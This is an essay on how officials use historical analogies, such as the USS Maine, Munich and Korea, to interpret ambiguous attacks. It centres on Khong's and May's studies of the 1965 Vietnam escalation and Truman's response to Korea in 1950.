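# Historical analogies and the interpretation of ambiguous attacks

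## What a historical analogy is and what makes an attack ambiguous

A historical analogy is an inference that because two events are alike in one respect, they are alike in another. Officials and commentators often draw one after an ambiguous attack, which is a harmful event whose cause, perpetrator or purpose nobody has yet established. Such an event may turn out not to be an attack. Historians and political scientists have studied these analogies chiefly in decisions about war, but people now also draw them in arguments about cyberattacks and failures of AI systems.

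### The USS Maine

At 9:40 p.m. on 15 February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour. It had been there for three weeks to defend American interests while Cuban rebels fought Spain. In *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, a reinvestigation he undertook as a US Navy admiral, Rickover (1976) reports that 266 of the 354 people aboard died. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, cabled that night that "public opinion should be suspended until further report." But he already suspected an attack. His first order on reaching the deck had been to post sentries against boarders, and two days later he told Washington that a mine had probably sunk the ship, though it might have been an accident.

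Before any American investigator had examined the wreck, John D. Long, the secretary of the Navy, noticed that people's politics predicted their view of the explosion. Those who wanted the United States to stay out of Cuba were convinced that the explosion was an accident, and those who wanted intervention were equally convinced that the Spanish had done it.

Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, reasoned from what had happened to earlier ships. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Analysis of the Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine* reprints a newspaper report of his argument, published three days after the explosion. Alger said investigators should first consider the causes the Navy had already had to guard against, the most common of which was fire in the coal bunkers. A recent bunker fire on the *Cincinnati* had ignited fittings and wooden boxes inside the adjacent magazine,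 where powder and shells were stored. He thought that ship would have blown up as the *Maine* did if the crew had not found the fire in time. He knew of no case in which a mine under a ship had set off its magazine. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, complained that Alger was taking the "Spanish side" and suspected an "act of dirty treachery".

On 21 March, a naval court of inquiry relying on reports from divers who could barely see blamed a mine for the explosion of the USS Maine. Congress declared war on Spain on 25 April. In 1911, a second board examined the wreck after engineers had pumped out the water around it. The board rejected the first court's main piece of evidence, a section of keel bent into an upside-down V, but found some plating folded inward about 45 feet further aft and blamed a mine there. Rickover later had two specialists in explosion damage, Ib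 Hansen and Robert Price, study the 1911 photographs. They found no trace of a mine and thought the most likely cause was a coal fire beside the magazine. In the review *Why did the USS Maine explode?* (2023), Navy historian Fahey calls the evidence for an internal accident overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody has direct proof of the coal fire.

It is harder to say how much the error contributed to the war. Fahey judges that the ship's loss probably made war inevitable, especially once the court had blamed a mine. Rickover thinks a finding of "internal explosion" or "cause unknown" would have left a slim chance of peace. He also doubts that any inquiry would have blamed a mine if the ship had blown up in an American or a friendly port with the same damage.

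### The form of the inference

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, writes the inference as a formula:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Someone who draws a historical analogy sees that events A and B share a feature X, knows that A also had a feature Y, and so expects B to have Y as well. A is the source case, the past event that supplies the lesson, and B is the target case, the present event to which the lesson is applied. In Alger's argument, the *Cincinnati* is the source case and the *Maine* is the target case. X is a coal bunker built against a magazine, and Y is a bunker fire that heats what is on the other side of the wall. Nobody had observed Y on the *Maine*, and the inference is both useful and risky because it supplies a fact that nobody has observed.

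The formula leaves out why X and Y go together, which matters a good deal. Alger could give a physical reason, since soft coal can ignite by itself and a thin steel wall conducts the heat. Two weeks before his interview appeared, a Navy board had warned of this danger and asked for double walls between coal and powder, according to the article reprinted by the Naval History and Heritage Command. On the *Maine*, according to Fahey, an eighth of an inch of steel separated the two. Alger's other argument was weaker. He knew of no mine that had exploded a magazine, and he concluded that, as far as anyone knew, a mine could not do so. But steel warships were new, and the Navy had seen few of them blow up from any cause, so the lack of a known case was weak evidence that it was impossible.

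A historical analogy is poor when the similarity between two events is conspicuous but has little to do with the conclusion drawn from it. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* draws on a finding from cognitive psychology that people mistake the salient features of an event for the significant ones, and so match cases by superficial similarities. For example, two surprise attacks may be similarly shocking but share nothing that would help predict what the attacker does next.

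### Three doubts about one event

An investigator at a disaster may be unsure what happened, who did it, and whether they meant to. All three were uncertain in Havana. The explosion could have begun inside or outside the hull. If somebody caused it, Rickover's candidates were a member of the crew, the Spanish authorities on the island, dissident Spaniards acting against their own government, and Cuban insurgents. The location of the blast did not establish intent, because an explosion inside the ship could have been sabotage and one outside it could have been an accident. There were therefore four logical possibilities, but the public debate covered only two.

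In 1898, people treated the cause of the Maine explosion, the intent behind it and the identity of the culprit as one question. They reasoned that an explosion from outside the ship was probably deliberate, and that Spain was to blame for a deliberate one because it was responsible for the safety of a visiting ship in its harbour. Once the court concluded from the bent steel that the explosion had come from outside, most Americans therefore thought they knew who had caused it and why, although the court had said that it could not fix responsibility on any person.

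Attribution is the finding of who or what caused an event and whether anyone intended it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes several types of attribution for attacks on computer systems and holds that all of them involve some factual uncertainty for the victim. Naming the party ultimately responsible is also largely a legal and political question. Lin includes history, along with technical forensics and intelligence, among the sources an investigator can properly use. A comparison with the past can therefore be good evidence, but it becomes a problem when it is used in place of evidence that nobody has collected yet.

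An analogy can supply an answer to each of the three doubts, because Y in the formula may be a cause, a culprit or an aim. Alger's comparison supplied a cause. A comparison with a suspect's earlier conduct supplies a culprit. An official who remembers that a government once cut a neighbour's electricity will think of that government at the next blackout. A comparison with the 1930s supplies an aim by presenting a small demand as the first step in a plan of conquest. In each case the speaker has only an expectation about the present event, not a finding, and after a few days of repetition listeners may no longer notice the difference.

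People have several times mistaken equipment failures for cyberattacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before pointing fingers after cyberattacks, Remember the Maine*, a 2016 opinion piece by a strategist at a security firm, recalls a water pump in Illinois that failed in 2011. Early accounts blamed Russian hackers, but the pump had broken down. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism coordinator, had blamed hackers for blackouts in Brazil in 2005 that investigators traced to soot on electrical insulators. The piece lists only failures, so it doesn't show how often first attributions are wrong. Its use of the *Maine* is itself an analogy, in which hasty accusation is X and error is Y. "Remember the *Maine*" was a battle cry in 1898. The strategist repeats it as a plea for published evidence, much as Rickover had ended his book with a lesson about competent technical inquiry.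 Speakers have thus drawn opposite advice from the same source case, depending on what they believed had sunk the ship.

### Four events and their usual lessons

Most of the later argument about ambiguous attacks draws on a few source cases. In *Is This Another Munich?*, Gural names Munich and Pearl Harbor as two of the most common in international relations, and complains that people who overuse them often misunderstand the history. Sputnik and Chernobyl are used similarly in discussions of technology.

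At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague the following March and invaded Poland in September 1939. People who use the Munich analogy argue that concessions to an aggressor lead to a larger war.

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. The United States declared war the next day. The usual lesson is that an enemy can strike without warning and that a country must prepare in advance.

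The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. The satellite harmed no one, but it travelled on a rocket built to carry nuclear warheads, and many Americans concluded that their rival had passed them. A "Sputnik moment" is an event that people take as proof that a rival has gained the lead in a technology and that their own country must overtake it.

A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The reactor's design was flawed, the operators had broken rules, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. People usually conclude that a country's own technology can fail catastrophically and that secrecy makes the failure worse.

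A comparison with Pearl Harbor is an attack analogy, one with Sputnik is a race analogy, and one with Chernobyl is an accident analogy. The first directs attention to an enemy to strike back at, the second to a rival to outrun, and the third to one's own engineers and regulators.

In most of the source cases, unlike in an ambiguous attack, it was also clear from the start who was responsible. Nobody doubted who had signed at Munich, whose aircraft were over Hawaii or who had launched the satellite. Only Chernobyl began as a puzzle, mainly for foreigners. On 28 April, staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, set off radiation alarms and at first looked for a leak in their own reactors. Someone who compares an unexplained event with Pearl Harbor is using a case in which the attacker and the intention were plain within minutes, but the comparison does not establish either for the new event.

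The lessons people draw from historical events are much simpler than the events themselves. An E-International Relations article describes the Munich lesson as a choice between appeasement and resistance, with no room for a policy that combines them, and proposes that lessons favoring action prevail over lessons favoring restraint. Even an accurate lesson may not be useful. The French built the Maginot Line after correctly concluding that defenders had the advantage in the First World War, but technology had changed by 1940. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had in mind *The Guns of August*, a popular book on the origins of the First World War. The article says the book's argument was mistaken but may still have helped to keep him cautious.

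### Whether analogies guide leaders or serve them

The central dispute is whether analogies shape what leaders think or are used to sell decisions they have already made. Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think through decisions as well as to justify them, an account he calls the analogical explanation (AE) framework. *Another Munich crisis?*, an article in The Strategist, an Australian defence institute's commentary site, argues that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners from the start. E-International Relations allows for both, with some officials moving from event to explanation to lesson and others starting with a policy and looking for a lesson that will sell it.

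The *Maine* shows why it is hard to tell whether someone is learning from an analogy or using it to justify a position. An opponent of intervention who cited Alger in February 1898 might have learned something from the *Cincinnati*, or might equally have wanted a respectable reason to keep out of Cuba. Nobody could tell which from the citation alone. It helps to separate three claims: that somebody spoke an analogy, that it persuaded others, and that it changed the speaker's own judgement. Each can be true without the next. A president may draw a comparison in a speech that moves the public, even though it played no part in the decision he had made the week before.

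Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Archives allow process tracing, which means testing a causal claim by following the documents of a decision step by step. A researcher can see whether an official used the analogy in private and before the choice, though not what he thought and never wrote down. Experimenters can give one group an analogy and withhold it from another. This is the cleanest test of whether the analogy alters judgement, but the subjects rarely carry a minister's responsibility. Studies of public rhetoric establish who used a comparison, how often and to whom, but they are weak evidence of what the speakers believed. The record of real incidents shows how early readings compared with later findings and what governments did in between, though not what the same government would have done without the analogy.

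A speaker can use a frightening comparison for what political scientists call securitization. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) defines this as a speech act that presents an issue as an immediate threat to the existence of something people value, such as a state. The relevant audience must accept the claim, and its acceptance makes emergency measures seem legitimate. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* places issues on a spectrum from those outside public debate, through those of ordinary politics, to those framed as matters of survival. It says that the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay and the expansion of surveillance after 2001 would probably not have existed without such a framing.

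An analogy to a past attack is well suited to securitizing an issue, which means persuading an audience to treat it as a security threat, because the audience already knows what happened in the earlier attack and how the country responded. The audience's acceptance shows only that it was persuaded, since a speaker who privately doubts the danger can securitize an issue as effectively as one who fears it.

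## How analogies entered the Vietnam decisions: the work of Khong and May

Political scientists disagree about whether analogies guide leaders or leaders use them as tools, and they have argued the question mainly by studying how the United States went to war in Vietnam. In 1964 the Americans were supporting the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, guerrillas supplied and directed by communist North Vietnam. The South was losing. By late 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had begun bombing the North and had sent 184,000 troops to the South, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* (1983). His officials left a full record of their deliberations, in which they talked a good deal about other wars.

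### May's three theses

As a young naval officer during the Korean War, the historian Ernest May joined the historical office of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the American armed forces, and wrote their first official history of the Cold War. He could read the secret papers and question the people who had written them. His former student Andrew Erdmann describes this in the Hoover Institution's *"Lessons" of the Past?* (2025), a panel discussion of May's work. Erdmann traces May's later interests to a 1962 essay that distinguished calculated policy, which officials reach by weighing alternatives, from axiomatic policy, which follows from a rule they already hold. May thought these rules were nearly always historical.

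In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), May argued that foreign policy makers are influenced by their beliefs about what history teaches, that they usually use history badly, and that they could use it more discerningly.

In support of the second thesis, May wrote that policymakers looking for an analogy "seize upon the first that comes to mind" (quoted in Mumford, 2015, *Parallels, prescience and the past*), without looking for other cases, checking how well the first one fits or asking how it might mislead them. His example is Franklin Roosevelt, who was so determined to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after the First World War that he worried too much about a revival of Germany and Japan and too little about the Soviet Union (*What If We Are Wrong?*, RealClearWorld's review of May's book).

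Khong recounts a more damaging case from the autumn of 1950. General Douglas MacArthur was advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. His superiors told him that China might enter the war if he went too far north. He refused to reconsider, protesting that stopping short of the river would appease the Chinese as Britain had appeased Hitler at Munich. China then attacked in force and drove his army back. Someone who reasons from Munich expects an enemy to advance when he meets weakness, and has no reason to expect him to fight because he feels threatened. Fifteen years later, officials deciding about Vietnam were using MacArthur's defeat as another analogy.

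May's third thesis needs examples of people who used history well, and the literature has few of them. Khong's example is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and partly because he did not want the world to see a "Pearl Harbor in reverse". Khong calls this an exception. But scholars usually start from wars that went badly and search the papers for analogies. Nobody has counted the crises that officials avoided because a comparison had made them careful. May's "usually" is therefore a historian's judgement about prominent American decisions rather than a measured rate.

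### Six uses of one comparison

Khong calls May's position the analytical view, because May assumes that policymakers use analogies to analyse a problem. In Khong's AE framework, this analysis consists of defining the situation, assessing the stakes, finding a response and evaluating the options. Analogies help policymakers with each of these tasks, including the evaluation, in which they predict whether a response will succeed, judge whether it is right and identify its dangers.

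Officials most often compared Vietnam to Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American and allied troops under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back and then moved north until China intervened. The war ended in 1953 close to the line where it had started, and South Korea survived.

An official who reasoned from Korea would see the conflict in Vietnam as one state's attack on another, backed by Moscow and Beijing. The North was sending men and weapons to guerrillas rather than tanks across a border, but he would regard that as the same aggression in a slower form. He would also think the stakes were very high. President Truman had fought in Korea because he believed that aggressors whom nobody resisted would go on to larger conquests, as they had in the 1930s. Seeing the same situation and the same stakes in Vietnam, the official would conclude that the United States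 should defend the South, with its own troops if necessary.

Korea also helped him compare kinds of intervention. The Americans had saved South Korea, so he could expect them to save South Vietnam. They had defended a victim of invasion with United Nations approval, so he could think the war in Vietnam just. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, so a campaign that threatened North Vietnam's survival might bring China in again.

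This warning is central to Khong's explanation. The other five uses all favour intervention, and officials could have drawn most of them from the Munich analogy. Only the memory of the Yalu gave officials reasons both to intervene and to hold back.

Officials could understand Korea correctly and still misapply it to Vietnam. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers did direct the Korean conflict, to the point of eclipsing the aims of local communists, and that critics of the Vietnam War have failed to appreciate this. The conflict in Vietnam had indigenous roots. American commanders used military options there that had seemed to work in Korea, and these failed. In Khong's formula, the officials understood A (Korea) well enough but wrongly thought that B (Vietnam) shared feature X.

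### What Johnson could have chosen

Johnson decided in stages. In November 1964 a group of officials under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, drew up three options. The United States could keep helping the South and occasionally striking back at the North. It could bomb the North heavily and fast until Hanoi gave way. Or it could increase the bombing gradually, leaving room to negotiate. Johnson leaned towards gradual pressure but put off most of it.

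On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and the president's national security adviser, was visiting Vietnam at the time. He recommended "sustained reprisal" in a memorandum excerpted in the historian KC Johnson's *Vietnam & Cold War*. The Americans had until then responded to particular attacks, but Bundy proposed air and naval action against the North in response to the whole Viet Cong campaign in the South. Regular bombing began in March but didn't prevent the South's defeat.

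By the summer the question was about ground troops. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told the president that the Viet Cong were winning. *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* (McNamara, 1965) lists three options. The United States could cut its losses and withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 men while its position probably grew weaker, or expand its forces substantially. When Johnson summed up for his National Security Council on 27 July, he divided expansion into three. He could use the Strategic Air Command's long-range bombers to force the North to submit. He could ask Congress for large sums, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing. Or he could give his commanders the men they said they needed without doing any of that. He chose the last, and announced the next day that the force would grow from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow.

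### What each source case favoured

Khong has to explain both why Johnson intervened and why he intervened in this way. He compares Korea with two other source cases, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. Dien Bien Phu is the valley in northern Vietnam where communist forces besieged a French garrison and captured it in May 1954, after which France gave up its war in Indochina. The table below shows what someone who accepted the usual lesson of each case would have expected from the main options in July 1965.

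| Option | Reasoning from Korea | Reasoning from Munich | Reasoning from Dien Bien Phu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw | Abandons a country the United States can save | Leads to a larger war later | Avoids a defeat that troops would only delay |
| Stay at about 75,000 men | The South probably falls | Resists too weakly | Prolongs a losing war |
| Send more men without a war footing | Can save the South while China stays out | Resists the aggressor | Repeats the French failure |
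| Go on a war footing or bomb the North massively | May bring China in | Resists the aggressor more firmly | Repeats the French failure at a higher price |

The Munich analogy rules out withdrawal but gives no reason to prefer a limited war to an unlimited one. If anything, someone who believed that Hitler would have backed down before a show of force should have wanted the heavier options. The Dien Bien Phu analogy supports leaving, and only the Korean analogy supports the choice Johnson made. Khong finds the same pattern in the decision about bombing. An official who remembered Korea would want to put pressure on the North but would fear that sudden, heavy bombing might provoke China, so he would choose to increase the bombing in steps.

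Khong tests his explanation with what political scientists call the congruence procedure. He works out which option a belief would favour and then checks whether the decision-maker took it. A match is weak evidence by itself, because a different belief or motive could favour the same option. Khong therefore adds process tracing, and looks in the documents for signs that officials used the analogy while they were deciding.

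Khong could draw on many relevant papers in Johnson's presidential library that had recently become public. He interviewed twelve people who had served in or around the government at the time, including McGeorge and William Bundy, Dean Rusk, who had been secretary of state, and George Ball, Rusk's deputy. Clark Clifford, an outside adviser to Johnson, answered a question in writing. Khong also counted the analogies that officials used in public and in private between 1950 and 1966, and Korea was the most common in both settings.

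Khong's best-known scene is a National Security Council meeting on 21 July 1965 about whether to send another 100,000 men. Ball argued against it. McGeorge Bundy, Rusk and McNamara each attacked his reasoning, and then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, lost patience. He thought staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked. The meeting was private, and the notes stayed in the archive for years.

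The evidence about Johnson himself includes a short note quoted in *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021): "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." The essay says that Johnson scribbled it to himself while deliberating, but Khong's accounts of the note disagree about who wrote it. If Johnson wrote it only for himself, he probably believed it. If an aide took it down at a meeting, Johnson may have been trying the argument out on his advisers or closing a discussion.

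Khong also gives reasons why the Munich analogy appeals to American leaders in particular. It suits their idea of the United States as a power that acts in time, and they connect it with the fear that allies will stop trusting a country that gives way. It also depends on a claim nobody can check, that firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler and prevented the Second World War, so a policymaker can assume that force would have worked then and will work now.

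### Ball's case from the French war

Ball opposed escalation from the autumn of 1964. He had worked as a lawyer for the French government during its war in Indochina, and he thought the Americans were about to repeat that war. In a memorandum to Johnson in June 1965, he pointed out that the French had lost after seven years of fighting, despite having 250,000 experienced soldiers in the field and about 200,000 Vietnamese fighting beside them. He doubted American troops would do better in the same jungles and rice paddies.

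McGeorge Bundy answered him within two weeks in a paper to the president on whether France in 1954 was a useful analogy for the United States in 1965. Bundy concluded that it was not. In his view, France had fought a colonial war with a divided public and unstable governments at home, while the Americans were helping an independent country and had public support at home.

This exchange bears on May's charge because Bundy did test an analogy, and wrote down how the two cases differed. But the analogy he tested was that of his opponent, Ball. In October 1964 Ball had examined the comparison with Korea and found that it failed on most counts. The United Nations had authorised the war in Korea, and South Korea had a stable government. The North Koreans had invaded with an army across a recognised border, whereas the North Vietnamese were infiltrating slowly. Ball's colleagues considered this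 list far less carefully than Bundy considered the French case. So the advisers had several comparisons available and criticised the ones whose conclusions they disliked, rather than simply seizing on the first one they thought of.

Ball's argument from the French war was also more than an analogy. In the Hoover Institution discussion, Philip Zelikow, a historian who taught with May, distinguishes between direct and indirect knowledge of the past. Direct knowledge is the earlier history of the people, institutions and dispute at hand, and indirect knowledge comes from comparing them with something else. He thinks officials neglect the direct kind. When Ball told Johnson how the Viet Minh, the movement that defeated the French, had fought in 1954, he was describing the same country and largely the same enemy leaders, whereas the Korean War offered only indirect knowledge of how Vietnamese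 communists would fight. Bundy's objection that Americans were not Frenchmen was reasonable, but it did not refute Ball's evidence about the enemy.

Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader and an old friend of Johnson's, objected to the other main comparison. According to Khong, he repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not "another Munich", but had no effect. Johnson had thus heard from people he respected, before July 1965, that his side's two favourite analogies did not fit.

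### Choices made for other reasons

All of these quotations are consistent with the view that officials use analogies to justify policies they have already chosen. On this view, Lodge wanted more troops and said what he thought would get them, while Ball wanted to leave Vietnam and so chose the war that France had lost as his comparison. Historians should then look elsewhere for the causes of the policies.

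Johnson's domestic programme is one possible alternative explanation. In July 1965 the bills for Medicare, which gave health insurance to the elderly, and the Voting Rights Act were close to final passage in Congress. If Johnson had withdrawn, conservatives would have blamed him for losing a country to communism. If he had put the nation on a war footing, Congress would have started debating the war and its cost. In "No Good Choices" (2008), Francis Bator, who had worked on Johnson's national security staff, argued that Johnson escalated quietly to protect his legislation. This is a serious rival to Khong's account because a president protecting his bills would have chosen the same option, sending more men without calling up the reserves, even if he had never thought about the Yalu.

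Not every political consideration favoured war, though. In February 1965 Hubert Humphrey, the vice president, sent Johnson a memorandum on the political consequences of escalation. He argued that Johnson, having just won an election by a landslide, could get out in 1965 at less political risk than in any other year. Not Even Past, a history site at the University of Texas, prints the memorandum and says there is no definitive evidence that Johnson read it, although his aide Bill Moyers later said he had handed it over. Humphrey supported his forecast by comparing Vietnam with the Korean War, which Americans had turned against by 1952 even though Truman could point to a plain invasion and the backing of the United Nations.

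Another explanation is that American leaders were protecting their reputation with allies. On 24 March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant to McNamara, drafted the memorandum *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (Hostos Community College, 1965). In an attached plan he gave rough weights to American aims, without mentioning 1938: 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

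The policy of containment, under which the United States had tried since 1945 to stop communism from spreading, also made intervention likely. The Wilson Quarterly treats it as the force behind the whole commitment, and notes that few people in Washington questioned applying it to Vietnam before late 1965. Mao Lin (2004), in *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, argues that the Johnson administration escalated to contain China, and did so gradually because China might intervene directly. This matches both halves of Khong's explanation. Korea was one reason to expect Chinese intervention, but China also shared a border with North Vietnam, had exploded an atomic bomb in October 1964 and was issuing its own warnings.

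Mumford proposes adding a seventh function to Khong's list: supplying a rationale for what an ideology already recommends. Khong distinguishes analogies, which are specific, from schemas, which are general views of how the world works. Mumford contends that after the attacks of September 2001, people's schemas determined which analogies they chose. Members of George W. Bush's administration who saw the world as a struggle between freedom and tyranny compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and their ideology kept them from considering cases that might have dissuaded them. Ideology likewise led opponents of the Iraq war to compare it to Vietnam. In 2007 Bush adopted his opponents' comparison but drew the opposite lesson, saying that this time the enemy would follow the Americans home if they left.

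Mumford presents this as a change, but that is the weaker part of his case, because he cites speeches, memoirs and journalism and doesn't count analogies before and after 2001. He also reports an episode that fits Khong's account better, in which Bush used one analogy to correct another when he had no public to persuade. At a National Security Council meeting the day after the attacks, Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking of the 1991 Gulf War. He had Vietnam in mind instead, and thought the Gulf War analogy was wrong because it would lead people to expect a quick and spectacular strike.

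### Evidence that would separate cause from justification

Mumford and Khong both discuss the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the Suez Canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower that the seizure was an opening move like Hitler's in the 1930s. Mumford thinks Eden deliberately invoked a good war to soften the image of a bad one. Khong thinks Eden had been more prescient than most about Hitler, applied the same pattern to Nasser and was convinced by it. The letter is compatible with either reading, because Eden was trying to persuade Eisenhower and may not have believed what he wrote. Most official papers are also written to persuade, so quotations from them cannot settle what their writers believed.

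If analogies only justified policies, officials would use them mainly in public and drop them in private. Khong's count of analogies used in private is good evidence against that. It isn't conclusive, because even in private Lodge had an audience on 21 July that included the president.

The justification view also implies that the comparisons should appear after the choice, and Khong's evidence on this is mixed. Officials were already citing Korea in the early 1960s, years before Johnson made his choice. But on 17 July 1965, four days before Lodge's outburst, McNamara's deputy cabled McNamara that the president currently intended to approve the troop increase. The July meetings may therefore have been partly a performance, in which Johnson let Ball speak so that nobody could later say he had not listened. *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)* describes further long discussions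 with advisers at Camp David as late as 25 July, but Johnson wrote that account afterwards and had a reason to appear undecided.

McNaughton's papers from March are better timed as evidence because he wrote them months before the decision. He argued that American policy was drifting because officials had found objections to every remedy, to heavy bombing, to a large deployment of troops and to a negotiated exit. In the attached plan he named "French-defeat" and "Korea" syndromes as obstacles to deploying troops. He was telling his superior privately that memories of two wars were holding his colleagues back, which is hard to explain if officials used analogies only to justify their decisions.

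Officials drew conflicting lessons from Korea, which complicates Khong's argument. In his account, the Korean analogy favoured sending troops in July, but in March it had been a reason not to, because many officers had come out of Korea resolved never to fight another land war in Asia. At the 21 July meeting, Ball showed the president a chart of how public support for the Korean War had fallen as casualties rose. NYSEAN's *Americanizing The Vietnam War*, a teaching case built on 19 documents from 1964 and 1965, asks students to play Clifford and explain why there were so many contradictory lessons of Korea. If Korea could support both sides, knowing that officials thought about it is not enough to predict what they chose. Khong has to show which lesson each of them drew, and his explanation is strongest for people whose reasoning he can follow on paper, such as Rusk and Ball, and weaker for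 Johnson, who wrote little down.

Another test is whether people who reason from different past cases interpret the same news differently. Khong examines this in part of his chapter on Dien Bien Phu. When another government fell in Saigon, Ball took it as a sign that the South could not be saved, just as the French had been unable to save it. Colleagues who thought of Korea concluded that the South needed American troops more urgently. The officials could have disagreed in the same way without any analogy, if some saw the war as aggression and others as a nationalist revolt, but they did express their disagreement in terms of earlier wars.

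The Vietnam papers give Khong no clear case of an adviser changing sides because of an analogy. If an adviser had favoured withdrawal, encountered the comparison with Korea and then come to favour sending troops, with his political interests unchanged, the analogy would be the obvious cause. But most of the advisers had settled views by the time the record becomes full, and the interviews took place some twenty years later, when everyone knew how the war had ended.

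The two views also overlap more than their defenders usually allow. Khong points out that Americans feared for their reputation, the motive to which McNaughton gave 70 per cent, partly because they believed that Britain had lost its own at Munich. Johnson's fear of the domestic political consequences also rested on an analogy. He later told his biographer Doris Kearns that losing Vietnam would have destroyed his presidency, as the communist victory in China in 1949 had damaged Truman's. He also told her that withdrawal would have repeated what Chamberlain did before the Second World War.

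Khong's evidence shows that officials used analogies in private before the 1965 decisions, so the analogies were not only for the public. McNaughton thought they were affecting what the government could do. The evidence doesn't show that Johnson would have chosen differently without Korea, because his bills in Congress and his fear of China also gave him reasons to fight the same limited war. The Vietnam record establishes beyond doubt that officials voiced analogies. It gives good support to the claim that analogies changed the judgement of some of the advisers who used them, though less for the president. It offers little evidence on whether analogies persuaded others, since nobody can point to a listener whom Lodge or Ball won over.

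Most of this evidence concerns how officials chose to respond to an enemy they had already identified. When the Viet Cong attacked Pleiku, Johnson's advisers knew who had done it without relying on analogies to Munich or Korea, and they argued about what to do next. The closest they came to debating attribution was over whether Hanoi was behind the whole war in the South or was helping a rebellion that had started there. The comparison with Korea suggested that Hanoi was behind the war, and the State Department took the same position in *Aggression from the North*, published in February 1965. Ball had seen the problem with this comparison the previous October. He reminded his colleagues that a United Nations commission on the spot had reported the 1950 invasion of South Korea within hours. In Vietnam there had been no single event to report.

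## Analogies in attacks whose author or purpose was unclear

On 25 June 1950 the United Nations commission in Seoul could report that North Korea was invading the South, but not who had ordered the invasion or how far they meant to go. American presidents faced similar uncertainty several times over the next 25 years and usually had only days to resolve it. Their officials used history in quite different ways in Korea, Cuba, the Gulf of Tonkin and the Gulf of Thailand, and in one of these crises history contributed little to their main mistake.

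### Korea, 1950

The Korean War Legacy Project, an oral-history archive, puts the invading force at 89,000 men. Nobody in Washington doubted that they came from North Korea, but Truman's advisers did not know whether Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, was carrying out his own plan or Stalin's, or whether a larger attack would follow elsewhere.

Truman was at home in Missouri and flew back from Kansas City. He spent part of the flight, which took a little over three hours, thinking about earlier cases in which the strong had attacked the weak. In a passage of his memoirs, published in French by CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of European history, he names Manchuria, which Japan seized in 1931, Ethiopia, which Italy invaded in 1935, and Austria, which Germany annexed in 1938. He remembered that the democracies had done nothing each time, and that this had encouraged the aggressors to go on.

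Truman's comparison with the 1930s also suggested who was behind the attack, though less openly. He wrote that "Communism was acting in Korea just as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had acted". He thus treated communism as the aggressor, with almost no role for Kim Il Sung, and used three separate governments as the model for a single movement.

The decision reversed a settled policy. According to American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had consistently opposed sending forces to Korea, and Truman had twice approved that position. But he committed aircraft and ships within two days of the invasion and ground troops within a week. *The Munich Analogy* attributes the change primarily to the comparison with the 1930s. Truman's memoirs cannot establish that, since he wrote them after the war, when he had reason to present the decision as a lesson learned.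 A remark he made during the crisis is better evidence. According to the New Statesman, he told an aide that Korea was "the Greece of the Far East" and that if the Americans were tough now, the communists would take no next steps. He was referring to the aid he sent to the anti-communist governments of Greece and Turkey in 1947. So he drew the same lesson from his own success as from the failures of the 1930s, that early resistance would prevent further aggression.

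Truman also had reasons to fight in Korea that had nothing to do with Manchuria. He thought of the United Nations as an American idea and did not want to fail it in its first big test. The Korean War Legacy Project notes that *The New York Times* was urging him to act or risk losing "half a world", and Republicans already blamed him for the communist victory in China.

Truman's interpretation of the enemy's purpose became more definite as the war went on. In his broadcast of April 1951, as reported in N.Z. Press Association's *Maintaining Freedom*, he described the invasion as part of a plan to conquer all of Asia, and the men in the Kremlin as conspirators against freedom everywhere. In support he read from an intelligence report of a speech that a North Korean officer had made to spies and saboteurs a month before the invasion, but the speech was weak evidence of what Stalin intended.

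Russia released many of the relevant Soviet papers in the 1990s, and they show that Truman was about half right. Kim proposed the invasion. Stalin refused him permission in 1949, but Kim kept asking, and in early 1950 Stalin changed his mind. When Kim came to Moscow that April, Stalin agreed to the invasion on condition that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, also agreed, which he did in May. Soviet officers then helped plan the attack, and the North Koreans carried it out with Soviet tanks. But Stalin told Kim that Soviet troops would not fight for him and that he must turn to Mao if he needed help.

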